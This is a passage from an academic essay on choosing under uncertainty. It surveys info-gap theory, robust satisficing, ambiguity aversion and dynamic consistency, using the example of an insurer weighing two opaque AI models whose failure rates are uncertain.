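There is less room for this when somebody outside the discussion has fixed the requirement. Suppose the insurer needs 48 a year to repay a loan and has enough reserves to even out good and bad years. It needs the reserves because the target applies to expected value, not to any single year. At a target of 48, W's robustness is 0.8 and C's is 1.85, so C is the more robust choice.

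A legal duty or safety standard may instead limit how often a harm can happen. If a regulator caps the annual chance of the loss at 5%, W's estimate can rise by 3 points, or 6 times its error scale, and C's can rise by 2 points, or half of its error scale. W is more robust under any cap above 2%, because C's larger benefit no longer counts. If the insurer must satisfy both the lender and the regulator, each model's robustness is the smaller of its two figures. That is 0.8 for W and 0.5 for C, so the insurer should choose W.

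Often no outside requirement exists. Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher and persistent critic of info-gap theory, objects in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that the theory takes a good-enough outcome as given. He argues that people cannot sensibly choose one until they know how much robustness they would have to give up for it. This is a fair point, and the practical answer is to show the directors the whole table so they can discuss whether the insurer needs more than 45. If they cannot explain why 50 would be adequate and 40 would not, a rule that depends on that difference is a poor guide.

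### Testing plans against many futures

RAND's method starts from many possible futures rather than a best estimate. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with a 2000 study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who asked whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. They simulated the energy decisions of people and firms, and selected 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the futures that the evidence allowed. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two, varying the five assumptions that mattered most to the decision. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if the technology either became cheaper with scale or spread as people learned about it. The method's last step is to search the remaining combinations of assumptions for cases that would overturn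 the result.

The analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well across most of these futures, but they are often reluctant to call any one policy the best. In 2006, Lempert and colleagues wrote that the method "does not determine the best strategy" and is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still presents the method as a way to make better decisions without better predictions.

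This approach is useful to buyers of AI models because it encourages them to improve their options. Suppose the insurer simulates a year of claims under many assumptions and finds that Model C misses a target of 40 only when its failure probability exceeds 12%. The insurer could then look for a change that helps in those cases, such as a staged release or the clerk's check on large payments described earlier. With a clerk who costs 10 a year and limits the loss to 200, Model C is worth 90 − 200p. It now meets the target up to a failure probability of 25%, and its robustness rises from 2.25 to 5.5, compared with 4 for W. The insurer gets most of C's benefit without needing to learn more about p.

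### Limiting how fast results fall short

An info-gap calculation stops at the point where an option first misses its target, so it shows nothing about how bad things become after that. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, developed a version for optimisation problems that limits how fast performance can fall below the target as the true distribution departs from the estimated one. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, write it in terms of costs. For benefits, the condition is

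r − E_P[value] ≤ k × d(P, P̂) for every distribution P.

Here P̂ is the distribution estimated from the data, and d(P, P̂) is the distance between it and P. The smallest k that satisfies the condition is the option's *fragility*, and the rule selects the option with the lowest fragility. An option whose estimated value is below r cannot qualify, because the distance from P̂ to itself is zero.

For Models W and C, the distance can be the percentage-point gap between the true and estimated failure probabilities. At a target of 40, the condition is hardest to meet if the loss is certain, when W is worth −440 and C is worth −400. W's fragility is therefore 480/98, or about 4.9 per point, and C's is 440/97, or about 4.5, so C is slightly less fragile. If the insurer measures distance in error scales instead, W's fragility is 2.4 and C's is 18.1, so W is much less fragile. Both rankings stay the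 same at a target of 50, so neither switches at 45. The two versions of robust satisficing can rank the models differently because the optimisation version also depends on very large errors.

Some evidence suggests that robust satisficing works when there are data to optimise on. Long and colleagues tested it on choosing an investment portfolio and on deciding how much stock to hold across a network. Its solutions did better than the alternatives on new data, which reduced the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency for the option with the best estimate to be overestimated. In experiments by Li and colleagues, it consistently did better than ordinary fitting to the data when samples were small or conditions changed. It was also less sensitive to its settings than a method that optimises for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one.

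But *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) reports that a worst-case method could earn more in total than satisficing when people correctly estimated how much conditions would change. Satisficing did better when they misjudged the size of the change, or when the aim was to reach a set value. One test simulated insulin dosing, with a target of keeping blood glucose within 10 mg/dl of the ideal level.

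These results come from problems that people can repeat and score, so they only indirectly support using the rule for a single choice between AI models. The underlying idea transfers more easily. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, measure a system's *stability* by the smallest change in its environment that pushes performance past a permitted limit. An insurer could test Model C this way by finding how much claims would have to differ from those in the trial before the error rate became unacceptable. However, Namkoong and colleagues prove that stability is harder to estimate when the permitted loss of performance is large. The insurer could therefore estimate the change that would make the model somewhat worse more easily than the change that would make it fail badly.

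### The case for good enough as a standard

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue that robust satisficing is the right standard under radical uncertainty, even for someone with unlimited time and intelligence. In their example, a student choosing a college could score each one on everything that matters to her and add up the weighted scores. But the scores may be wrong, her interests may change, and her happiness may depend on a roommate she hasn't met. More calculation would not supply the missing probabilities. They think she should choose the college that would still be satisfactory if many of her guesses were wrong. Similarly, someone saving for retirement could look for the strategy that produces $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of the one with the highest expected return.

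The argument is most convincing when several options look about equally good. A student may be unable to tell which of five excellent colleges is best, but one of them may hold up much better if her favourite professor leaves. She can choose that college without giving up any expected quality. The argument is less convincing for models W and C, because choosing W for its robustness means giving up 35 in estimated value.

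The retirement example also relies on a sharp line at $1 million. Most savers would be nearly as happy with $990,000 and much less happy with $300,000, but a strategy that misses the target counts as a failure either way. A target makes more sense when the consequences change abruptly, as they would if an insurer lost its licence for falling below a legal minimum. Expected utility theory can also represent that situation, by assigning a utility of 1 to every acceptable outcome and 0 to every other. The insurer would then choose the model with the best chance of an acceptable outcome. In such a case, the two theories differ in whether the insurer needs probabilities to choose.

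### Are the probabilities only hidden?

Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that it can. They focus on the RAND version, in which an analyst may prefer the option that does well under more of the probability distributions the evidence allows. They compare the distributions to members of a committee. Listening to the majority seems more sensible than letting the most pessimistic member decide, as maxmin does, but there are infinitely many distributions, so someone has to decide how to measure a majority.

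For example, Model C meets a target of 50 when p is at most 10%. This covers 64% of the range from 1% to 15% if the insurer measures the range in percentage points, but 85% if it measures in ratios, so that going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 5% to 10%. A rival that met the target over 75% of its own range would beat Model C on the first measure and lose to it on the second. Whichever measure the insurer picks will behave like second-order weights. Savage argued that anyone with such weights can average them into a single probability, which robust satisficers wanted to avoid.

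Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer. Second-order weights are probabilities only if exactly one distribution in the set is correct. Some philosophers think that when evidence is vague, our opinions should be vague too, and that the whole set represents such an opinion. In that case no single distribution is correct, so a measure of how many distributions in the set favour an option is not a probability that any of them is true. But Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. They observe that RAND's researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that there is something to know. The answer is also much weaker when the set contains possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen. Nor does it help the insurer much if p is the rate at which Model C would fail over a long run of similar claims, because that rate has a true value even if nobody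 will ever observe it.

Schwartz and colleagues give a more direct reply. If one college has three biologists in the student's field and another has only one, more biologists can leave the first college before she regrets choosing it. She can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave. The reply works because she is counting the same kind of event at both colleges. In the insurer's case, the errors differ in size and concern different models, and the rule treats 4 points of error in one as equal to half a point in the other. Only a belief that errors of those sizes are about equally likely seems to justify treating them as equal.

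Such a belief would also explain why the rule can work well. Schwartz and colleagues say that under certain conditions, more robustness means a higher probability of a satisfactory outcome. Suppose the errors follow bell curves whose standard deviations are the error scales. At a target of 40, W has an over 99.9% chance of meeting the target and C has a 98.8% chance. At a target of 50, W's chance is 50% and C's is 96%. The more robust model is more likely to meet the target in both cases, and to know this the insurer needs to know only that the two curves have the same shape. Assuming the same shape is weaker than assuming a full set of weights, but it is still an assumption about probabilities.

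### Why settle for good enough?

Another problem is that, on the same figures, choosing W at a target of 40 raises the chance of meeting the target by little more than one percentage point but lowers the estimated value by 35. Someone who wants robustness could still care how much each model is worth. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robustness and satisficing are logically separate. An older rule, Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, picks the option that is best under the largest share of the distributions. Model C is better than W over 64% of the range between 1% and 15%, so Starr's rule selects C without using a target.

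Simon's reason for adding a target applies to a person who examines options one at a time and stops at the first adequate one, but here all the options are in view. The philosopher Michael Slote defended choosing a satisfactory option even when a better one is available without further sacrifice. His view could allow someone to pick an option that is worse in every respect. A robust satisficer can avoid this by using the target as a first test, then choosing on other grounds among the options that pass equally well.

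The reason they find most promising comes from voting theory. Starr's rule resembles an election in which each distribution counts as a vote for the option that does best under it, and such elections are vulnerable to vote-splitting. Suppose the supplier offers Model C in two nearly identical versions, one slightly better when p is below 5.5% and the other when p is between 5.5% and 10%. Each version now gets 32% of the votes, and W wins with 36%, although W has not improved.

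Robust satisficing resembles *approval voting*, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate, with distributions in the place of voters. If the target is 60, each version of C meets it under half of the distributions and W meets it under none, so the extra version makes no difference. This holds only if the target is a fixed amount. RAND's analysts usually define a satisfactory result by its regret, and then adding an option can change which of the others are satisfactory, just as it can change the ranking under minimax regret. RAND's researchers defend using regret on the grounds that leaders want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that irrelevant options not affect the choice. They add that a catastrophe has zero regret if nothing better was available, even though it is still a catastrophe.

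This gives a board a good reason to prefer a fixed target over regret, but a weaker reason to have a target at all. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite but worse than other systems. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to their defence. For instance, the insurer could compare the models two at a time. Either version of C beats W under 64% of the distributions, so splitting C would not help W, and nobody would need to decide what is good enough.

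### Robust near the estimate

Info-gap theory finds the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure, which engineers and mathematicians have long known as a *radius of stability*. Sniedovich's main criticism is that this distance does not identify the widest range of satisfactory conditions. If the estimate is poor, he argues, robustness around it is of little use.

Suppose a model misses the insurer's target only when between 11% and 13% of claims arrive in a second language. Below 11% there are too few such claims to matter, and above 13% the insurer would hire translators. If the best estimate is 10%, the model has a robustness of one percentage point, even though it meets the target at almost every possible share. A rival that meets the target only between 5% and 15% has a robustness of five points, so info-gap theory favours the rival. That is sensible if the true share is probably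 close to 10%, but if the 10% is just a guess, the first model is safer. The theory therefore suits moderate errors around a decent estimate, but its supporters recommend it for severe uncertainty.

Schwartz and colleagues accept that the method starts from the best available model, and that people must be willing to judge what they know and what they don't. In simple cases a bad estimate may do little harm. W and C both become steadily less valuable as failures become more likely, so neither has an isolated range of failure rates where it does badly. If the estimate for C is 1% instead of 3%, the curves cross at about 43.6, and if it is 8%, at about 48.6. An insurer that needs 40 should choose W in all three cases. But if the estimate is 10% or more, W is at least as robust as C at every target that W can meet.

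Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a simple case of maxmin rather than a new theory. Schwartz and colleagues call maxmin "a kind of cousin", and Sniedovich answers that it is the grandmother. He is right about the mathematics. Maxmin fixes the range of error and finds the model with the highest guaranteed value, while info-gap theory fixes the value and finds the model that guarantees it over the largest range. If the insurer allows errors of up to one scale, the guaranteed values are 47.5 for W and 65 for C, so maxmin selects C. At two scales both models guarantee 45, and at three W wins by 42.5 to 25. Info-gap theory's ranking of the models reverses at the same point. The difference between the methods still matters in practice, because an insurer may know its loan payments exactly and have no idea where to set an upper bound on p.

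Sniedovich continued the dispute in *Review 2-2022* (2022), which reviews a chapter Ben-Haim published in 2019. His most serious point for a buyer of opaque models may come from *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), where he argues that vast regions of the possible conditions may have no effect on the result. At a target of 50, Model C's robustness of 1.75 covers failure probabilities up to 10%. Suppose that any fault bad enough to push the probability higher would also raise the loss to 50,000. C's robustness would still be 1.75, and the insurer would still choose it. The version by Long and colleagues would reflect the change, because its condition covers every distribution. An insurer using info-gap theory would have to add a separate requirement, such as a limit on the chance of a bankrupting loss, and estimate that chance for both models.

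## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

An insurer that follows maxmin, or the smooth rule with enough aversion, will sometimes give up a higher average value for better-known odds. Bayesians, who follow Savage in assigning each event a single probability, consider this a mistake. They and defenders of ambiguity aversion disagree about whether people with little evidence should settle on a probability anyway, and whether people who refuse can still make sensible decisions as new information arrives.

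### The case for admitting ignorance

*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that breaking the axioms can be more rational than keeping them. Its premises are that the evidence about many events does not single out one probability, that picking one anyway is arbitrary, and that a rational choice needs good reasons as well as consistency with the person's other choices. If this is true, people who make up a probability to satisfy the axioms become more consistent, but they act on a belief they cannot justify.

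To show how little evidence a person may have for a probability, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler imagine a public talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who sees the poster has no idea whether the words refer to enzymes, grammatical structures or objects in algebra. That person could give a 50% probability that all cydophines are abordites. But all abordites might be cydophines instead, or the two might never overlap or be unrelated, and treating these four possibilities as equally likely would give 25%. In an earlier paper, *Rationality of Belief* (2004), they compare a coin that its owner has tossed 1,000 times, with 500 heads, and a coin that a stranger has just produced. A Bayesian would probably give heads a 50% chance with both coins, although only the figure for the first coin is based on evidence.

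A Bayesian can reply that there is no correct probability for the evidence to identify. The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that "probabilities do not exist" outside people's opinions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, point out that on this view, ambiguity-averse people are being cautious about something that doesn't exist. They also consider a milder view from the mathematician Émile Borel, who defined the true probability as the one the best-informed people would agree on. On Borel's view, caution makes sense mainly when someone else knows more and might use that knowledge against you.

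De Finetti's objection is weak for Model C, because p is a long-run frequency and an insurer can be wrong about its value. Borel's definition also fits, because the developer has seen evidence about the model that the buyer has not.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that it is irrational to pick probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. They give the example of a public health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths from a virus and cause others, and nobody knows the rates. Some babies will die whatever the official decides, and the official will have to face their parents. Similarly, a government should not go to war over a suspected weapons programme on the assumption of a 90% chance that the weapons will soon be ready, if it has no better reason to assume 90% than 20%.

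Bayesians answer that the official has to act, and that every option amounts to a bet. An insurer that values money linearly and takes Model W is acting as if p were at least 10%, even if nobody on the board has named a figure. The alternatives to a single probability are arbitrary too, since an insurer that follows maxmin has to choose an upper bound for p. This objection seems right, but a range can still be easier to defend than a single number. A board could probably persuade an auditor that p lies between 1% and 15%, but would have more trouble persuading them that p is 3.6%.

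Gilboa and colleagues also doubt that Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities from preferences, can help someone who doesn't already have a probability. In their example, Bob has to choose between bets on whether a nuclear war will break out in Asia within five years. He has no settled preferences about such bets, and it would be odd if he did. He would sensibly assess the chance of war first and then choose, so if he can't assess it, he has no settled preferences from which the theorem could derive a probability.

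Their argument that coherence is not enough relies on the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors cannot recognise the depth of his ideas. He updates by Bayes' rule and satisfies all of Savage's axioms, yet he is deluded. The example shows that coherent beliefs can be irrational, but coherence could still be necessary for rationality. A Bayesian could add that beliefs must also respect the evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept in their later *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

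The real disagreement is about what to do when reasons don't settle the choice. Gilboa and colleagues compare this situation to a moral conflict. Someone may think it right to give money to a beggar and also right to treat all equally poor people alike, but be unable to do both. They think a decision maker in this position has to compromise, either by keeping to a default, such as standard medical practice, or by planning for the worst case. They accept that keeping to the default may be mere status quo bias, and that planning for the worst case violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that in some situations there may be no perfectly rational choice.

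This argument permits ambiguity aversion but does not favour it. An insurer that already uses Model C could keep it as the default, and an optimist who uses the Hurwicz criterion with little weight on the worst case also admits not knowing p. Anyone who thinks the insurer ought to be averse needs a further reason, such as a duty to put the burden of proof on the opaque model.

Gilboa and colleagues also argue that the sure-thing principle is less compelling in some problems than in others. In the 90-ball urn, the shared outcome depends on whether the ball is yellow, which the bettor will see. With one known and one unknown urn, applying the principle requires a contrived event, such as "the known urn gives black and the unknown one red, or the reverse". The bettor draws from only one urn, so she will never find out whether this happened. Choosing between Models W and C is more like the two-urn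 case, because a full description of the possibilities has to cover what each model would have done, including the one not chosen. An insurer can partly get around this by running the unused model in the background on the same claims, but it still would not learn, for example, how a court would have treated a letter that the model wrote and nobody sent.

### The urn with information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a test of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 2001. Under this test, a choice is rational for a person if she does not regret it after someone explains the decision to her without giving her new facts. Ellsberg's choices seem to pass, since several experts heard the explanation and still made the same choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that these choices fail the test when the decision unfolds in stages.

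An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A bettor has a ticket that pays 10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, and she must add either black or red as a second winning colour. She follows maxmin and values money linearly. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, she applies Bayes' rule to each possible mix, so the chance of black becomes 30/(30 + r), where r is the number of red balls in that mix.

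| When she judges the ticket | With black added | With red added |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | Wins with a chance of 1/3 to 1; worth at least 3.33 | Wins with a chance of 2/3; worth 6.67 |
| After hearing "not yellow" | Wins with a chance of 1/3 to 1; worth at least 3.33 | Wins with a chance of 0 to 2/3; worth at least 0 |

Before she learns anything about the ball, she prefers red. Red and yellow together guarantee an expected value of 6.67, because having fewer balls of one colour means having equally more of the other. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, yellow no longer offsets the uncertainty about red, so she prefers black.

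The cost to her depends on how she deals with the change. Suppose she doesn't foresee it. She can have a free fixed ticket on black or yellow, or pay 0.10 for one that lets her choose between black and red after hearing whether the ball is yellow. She pays because she plans to choose red, but when the ball turns out not to be yellow, she chooses black. She ends up 0.10 worse off than with the free ticket whatever the colour of the ball, which is a *dominated* choice.

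If she foresees the change, she would rather not hear the news. Choosing now secures 6.67, but if she hears the news first, she will end up with black or yellow, which secures only 3.33. So she would pay up to 3.33 to stay uninformed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who declined to look at free data should be embarrassed. They find this *information aversion* especially strange because people usually justify ambiguity aversion by their lack of information.

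She could also make a plan and stick to it. Suppose the ticket at first pays nothing on yellow, and she can pay a fee to raise that payment to 10. She will then hear whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, choose between black and red. If the fee is 3, paying it and planning on red secures 3.67, more than the 3.33 she gets by keeping her money and planning on black. If the fee is 4, she should not pay. So when the ball is not yellow, she bets on red if she has paid and on black if she hasn't, although the remaining choice is the same. Her bet therefore depends on a sunk cost, which economics students learn early on to ignore.

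### Two out of three

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that none of this behaviour is new to specialists or irrational in itself. It comes from a conflict between two principles. *Consequentialism* requires a choice to depend only on what can still happen, not on past actions or on prizes the person can no longer win. *Dynamic consistency* requires people to remain willing to carry out the plan that seemed best at the start.

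Together the principles rule out Ellsberg's choices. Suppose two tickets differ only in whether yellow pays 0 or 10. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, the holder of either ticket faces the same choice between black and red, so by consequentialism she should choose the same colour with both. By dynamic consistency, she should have planned on that colour from the start. But in Ellsberg's pattern she plans on black when yellow pays 0 and on red when it pays 10. A theorist can therefore keep any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in describing attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

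The bettor who sticks to her plan gives up consequentialism. Economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff worked out how her beliefs would have to change for her to want to stick to the plan. After paying the fee of 3, she would disregard every mix with fewer than 15 red balls. Black and red would then both secure 3.33, so she could follow her plan without regret. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs about the ball should not depend on whether she paid, because she has learned the same thing about it either way.

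Siniscalchi defends the logic of this approach but shares some of the doubts about it. In his example, an urn has 30 black balls, at most 30 red ones, and some yellow ones. A bettor who follows one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules hears that the ball drawn is not yellow. If yellow would have paid 0, she keeps all the possible mixes under consideration. If yellow would have paid 1, she keeps only the mix with 30 black and 30 red, so her ambiguity disappears because of a prize she can no longer win. This is hard to reconcile with Ellsberg's idea that ambiguity depends on the quality of a person's information. A plan can still be worth keeping, but an honest bettor would say that she was following a plan, not that her evidence about the balls had changed.

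### Refusing information to keep a plan

Siniscalchi himself keeps consequentialism and lets the bettor anticipate her future choices. He denies that she is averse to information. By declining to hear about the ball, she gives up information but ensures that she gets the colour she now wants. If she could commit to red, hearing the news could do her no harm, because she could ignore it. More generally, information never has negative value for someone who can commit to any plan.

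In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example the information is useless, because she can choose red or yellow without it. Siniscalchi therefore changes the bets. Without information, she must choose between a ticket on black or yellow and a ticket on red alone, and the better of these secures 3.33. With information, she can plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red if it is not, which secures 6.67. But if she can't commit to this plan, she will switch from red to black after hearing "not yellow", which again secures only 3.33, so the information gains her nothing.

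Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes, because a craving is a physical fact that he cannot reason away. But they think a person can change her way of handling uncertainty if it leads her to avoid evidence, because she devised it to help her think. Siniscalchi answers that she has already had the chance to reconsider, and that if she understands the consequences and still holds these preferences, the critics are only expressing their own taste for dynamic consistency.

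He is right that her behaviour involves no contradiction. But it still puts her at a disadvantage, because she would pay fees to stay uninformed and there is useful information she can't use. These disadvantages are a reason to reconsider, even if they don't prove her irrational. An organisation can avoid most of them if it is better at keeping to plans than she is.

### Beliefs that never call for a reversal

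Epstein and Schneider (2003) kept both principles and restricted the set of priors instead. Their condition, *rectangularity*, applies to a particular sequence of news. The decision maker specifies a range of probabilities for what the news will be and, for each possible piece of news, a separate range for what will happen next. The set of priors must contain every combination of probabilities from these ranges. Maxmin then never leads to a reversal, and the decision maker can plan by working backwards from the last decision.

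The bettor's beliefs about the urn do not meet this condition. If all sixty unknown balls are yellow, the chance that the ball drawn is not yellow is 1/3. If all sixty are red, the chance that a ball that is not yellow is black is also 1/3. Multiplying these gives black a probability of 1/9, but she knows it is 1/3. Her beliefs would meet the condition if the news were about whether the ball was black, because the chance of that is the same for every mix.

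Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, propose a way to repair such a set. They treat the priors as experts' opinions and add experts until the opinions form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. For the urn, the enlarged set allows black any probability from 1/9 to 1. Red or yellow now secures nothing, while black or yellow still secures 3.33, so the bettor adds black from the start and never changes her mind. But she now acts as if the probability of black could be 1, even though she knows that only a third of the balls are black.

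The smooth rule needs a similar restriction. More generally, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) proved in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that, under a standard assumption about such plans, people who plan their consumption over time by working backwards must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. The exponential φ represents this attitude, but Berger and Bosetti found a different one in their experiment.

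Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that theorists have applied dynamic consistency to the wrong plans. In his example, an investor in a start-up drug company knows there is a one-third chance that its only product will perform at a regular level, but has no idea how the remaining probability divides between good and bad. The usual argument assumes she expects to hear only whether the performance is bad, but she might think the company could also say nothing. She could then want one investment after hearing "not bad" and another after silence, and her present preference can match only one of these. A difference between her present choice and her choice after "not bad" therefore doesn't prove her inconsistent. Hill shows that if she is sure she will hear only whether the performance is bad, consistency does require a rectangular set.

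He reaches a similar conclusion about refusing information. An investor who satisfies his version of dynamic consistency will refuse information only if it has an *opportunity cost*, meaning that accepting it would compromise other information she expected to get. Suppose she expects to learn whether the performance is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. She should accept if she would learn both, but she may reasonably refuse if the new report would replace the one she expected.

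This explains some refusals well, but it fits the urn less easily, because no other news is at stake there. Hill proves that information is worth having in every decision only if the priors a person holds after accepting it all belong to the set she would have held after refusing. In the urn, a set that satisfies this condition and is also rectangular can contain only one prior. So the bettor would have to settle on a single probability for red as soon as she agreed to listen, before hearing anything about the ball. Hill defends the idea that choosing to learn can change present beliefs, because it changes what people expect to believe later. But agreeing to listen gives the bettor no information about how many balls are red, and a Bayesian might say that she should have settled on a probability in the first place.

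### What a written policy can do

An insurer could face the same problem as the bettor. Suppose stormy and calm years are equally common, and Model W's chance of the loss averages 2% across them. The insurer doesn't know the chance in each kind of year. It could be 4% in stormy years and zero in calm ones, the reverse, or anything in between. Suppose also that new evidence has reduced the upper bound on Model C's chance of the loss to 11% in any weather, so that C is worth at least 45. A maxmin insurer prefers W, which is worth 50.

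Now the insurer can get a free, reliable forecast of next year's weather before it chooses. If the forecast is for storms, W's chance of the loss could be as high as 4%, so its lowest possible value is 40 and the insurer switches to C. If the forecast is for calm, the insurer switches to C for the same reason, so it knows beforehand that it will abandon W whatever the forecast. A Bayesian with any fixed view of how the losses divide between stormy and calm years might switch after one of the forecasts but not both, because W's values in the two kinds of year must average 50.

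Siniscalchi's reply is the most useful here. The insurer's board can adopt a policy of using W next year whatever the forecast, and make the policy hard to change. That secures 50, compared with the 45 the insurer could secure if its managers chose after reading the forecast. The insurer also need not avoid the forecast, which its staff can still use to plan for storm claims.

The managers may ask why they should follow the policy once they know a storm is coming and C has the higher guaranteed value. The board can answer that it judged the policy over both kinds of year, and that if W is worse than average in storms, it must be better than average in calm weather. This is a good answer for an organisation that expects to operate for many years, or that must defend its whole procedure to a regulator. It is less persuasive if one bad stormy year could bankrupt the firm.

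Epstein and Schneider's restriction removes the need for enforcement, since the managers will never want to depart from the plan. But if the insurer enlarges its set of priors to make it rectangular, it must allow that W's chance of the loss could be 4% in both kinds of year. W's lowest value is then 40, so the insurer prefers C from the start. Enlarging the set also discards the 2% average, the insurer's best evidence about either model. This approach suits an organisation that cannot bind its managers, or one that has separate estimates for each kind of year but no reliable overall figure.

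Based on Hill's work, a board can list the reports it expects before it chooses a model, then check whether a new source of information would replace an existing one. For example, a supplier might offer an insurer a free safety certificate on condition that the insurer gives up access to the model's error logs. Turning down the certificate would not be avoiding evidence, because the insurer would lose the logs by accepting it.

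A good policy says what the insurer will do after each report on the list, which will often mean changing models. If an audit established that p was below 5%, the insurer should take C. News that nobody expected should reopen the decision, because the board could not have considered it when it judged the plan. Otherwise, a rule meant to stop managers from reacting badly to a weather forecast could also stop them from reacting to a fault nobody had imagined.

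### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that a coin toss can remove the ambiguity. Suppose one urn offers a known 49% chance of a prize, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people would take the 49% over a bet on either colour from the second urn. But they could toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. This would give them a 50% chance of winning, whatever the ratio.

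A similar argument applies to the 90-ball urn. A fair coin toss decides which bet each package gives. The first package gives bet I (red) on heads and bet IV (black or yellow) on tails, while the second gives bet II (black) on heads and bet III (red or yellow) on tails. Whatever colour is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer a 50% chance of winning. Yet someone with Ellsberg's preferences prefers the first package's bet whether the coin lands heads or tails.

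Defenders of ambiguity aversion can accept part of this. A maxmin bettor who treats the coin as a hedge will toss it, in line with Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom. But she can't justify taking the 49% bet when she has a coin. The hedge does depend on how she thinks about the toss. *Randomize at your own Risk* explains that the argument works only if people treat the two gambles as one and the uncertainty about the urn is resolved before the coin lands. If the coin lands first, she has an ordinary bet on red at unknown odds and may want the known urn again, so here too she may have to commit herself.

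The objection is much weaker for the choice between models. Tossing a coin to choose between red and black removes the ambiguity because they are opposite bets, so any mix that is bad for one is good for the other. The insurer has no option that pays more when Model C fails more often. If it tosses a coin between W and C, the result is worth 72.5 on average if p is 1%, but only 37.5 if p is 15%, which is less than the 50 it gets by choosing W. Tossing a coin between C and a similar opaque model doesn't help either if both fail in the same conditions.

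The opposite bet would have to gain value when C turns out to be unreliable. The team of human adjusters from the discussion of regret was such a bet, worth 20 if p was 1% and 80 if p was 15%. If both scale down evenly, giving half the claims to C and half to the team is worth between 52.5 and 57.5 across the range of p. This is always better than W, so an insurer with this option should not choose W out of caution. Few buyers have such a team, however. Insurance against C's failures would also offset the losses, but the seller faces the same unknown odds and will probably charge for them.

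### Robustness instead of aversion

Random choice can also be an argument against optimism. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) retells Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life has utility 0 if no god exists and −10 if one does. A life in a particular faith has utility 9 if its god exists, −11 if a different god does and −1 if there is none. Blaise has no idea which god exists, if any, and is drawn to faith because he could gain much and lose little by it. Since the evidence favours no faith over another, he decides to pick one at random. But with more than 20 faiths to choose from, a random pick is worse than a secular life whether or not a god exists.

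Blaise then realises that any other arbitrary way of choosing a faith would be no better. Joining one makes sense only if its god has at least a 5% chance of existing, and he cannot assign that chance to more than 20 rival gods at once. A buyer could reason the same way about thirty suppliers who each claim, on equally thin evidence, that only their opaque model is safe.

Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion have failed to explain why Ellsberg's choices are rational. But he thinks ambiguity is real and that the rational response is robustness. He starts from the unanimity rule, under which some options are not comparable. In the urn with information, neither black nor red is better for every possible mix, either before or after the bettor hears that the ball is not yellow. She has no preference to reverse, so the dynamic argument does not apply to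 her. But she still has to pick a colour, so Nehring needs a further theory of what makes a choice robust.

On Nehring's account, robustness depends on the other options available, so he gives up a kind of consistency that most economists consider essential to rationality. Blaise's argument against faith worked because there were many equally good faiths. If a repressive state bans all but one, the argument no longer applies, even though Blaise has learned nothing new about any god. Similarly, a buyer who rightly rejected thirty indistinguishable suppliers would have to reconsider if only one remained. If people insist on consistent choices anyway, Nehring finds that a form of maxmin follows, and he calls the resulting ambiguity aversion only "semi-rational".

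## When the model or an attacker may work against the user

The balls in Ellsberg's urns stay the same whatever the bettor chooses. Outside the laboratory, somebody can often change the odds after seeing the bet, or offers the bet only because they know the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this may explain why people avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's experiments. People learn from buying used cars or betting on horses to be wary when the other side may know more, and they carry the habit into experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them. On this view, avoiding unknown odds makes sense when an opponent can manipulate them but is a mistake otherwise.

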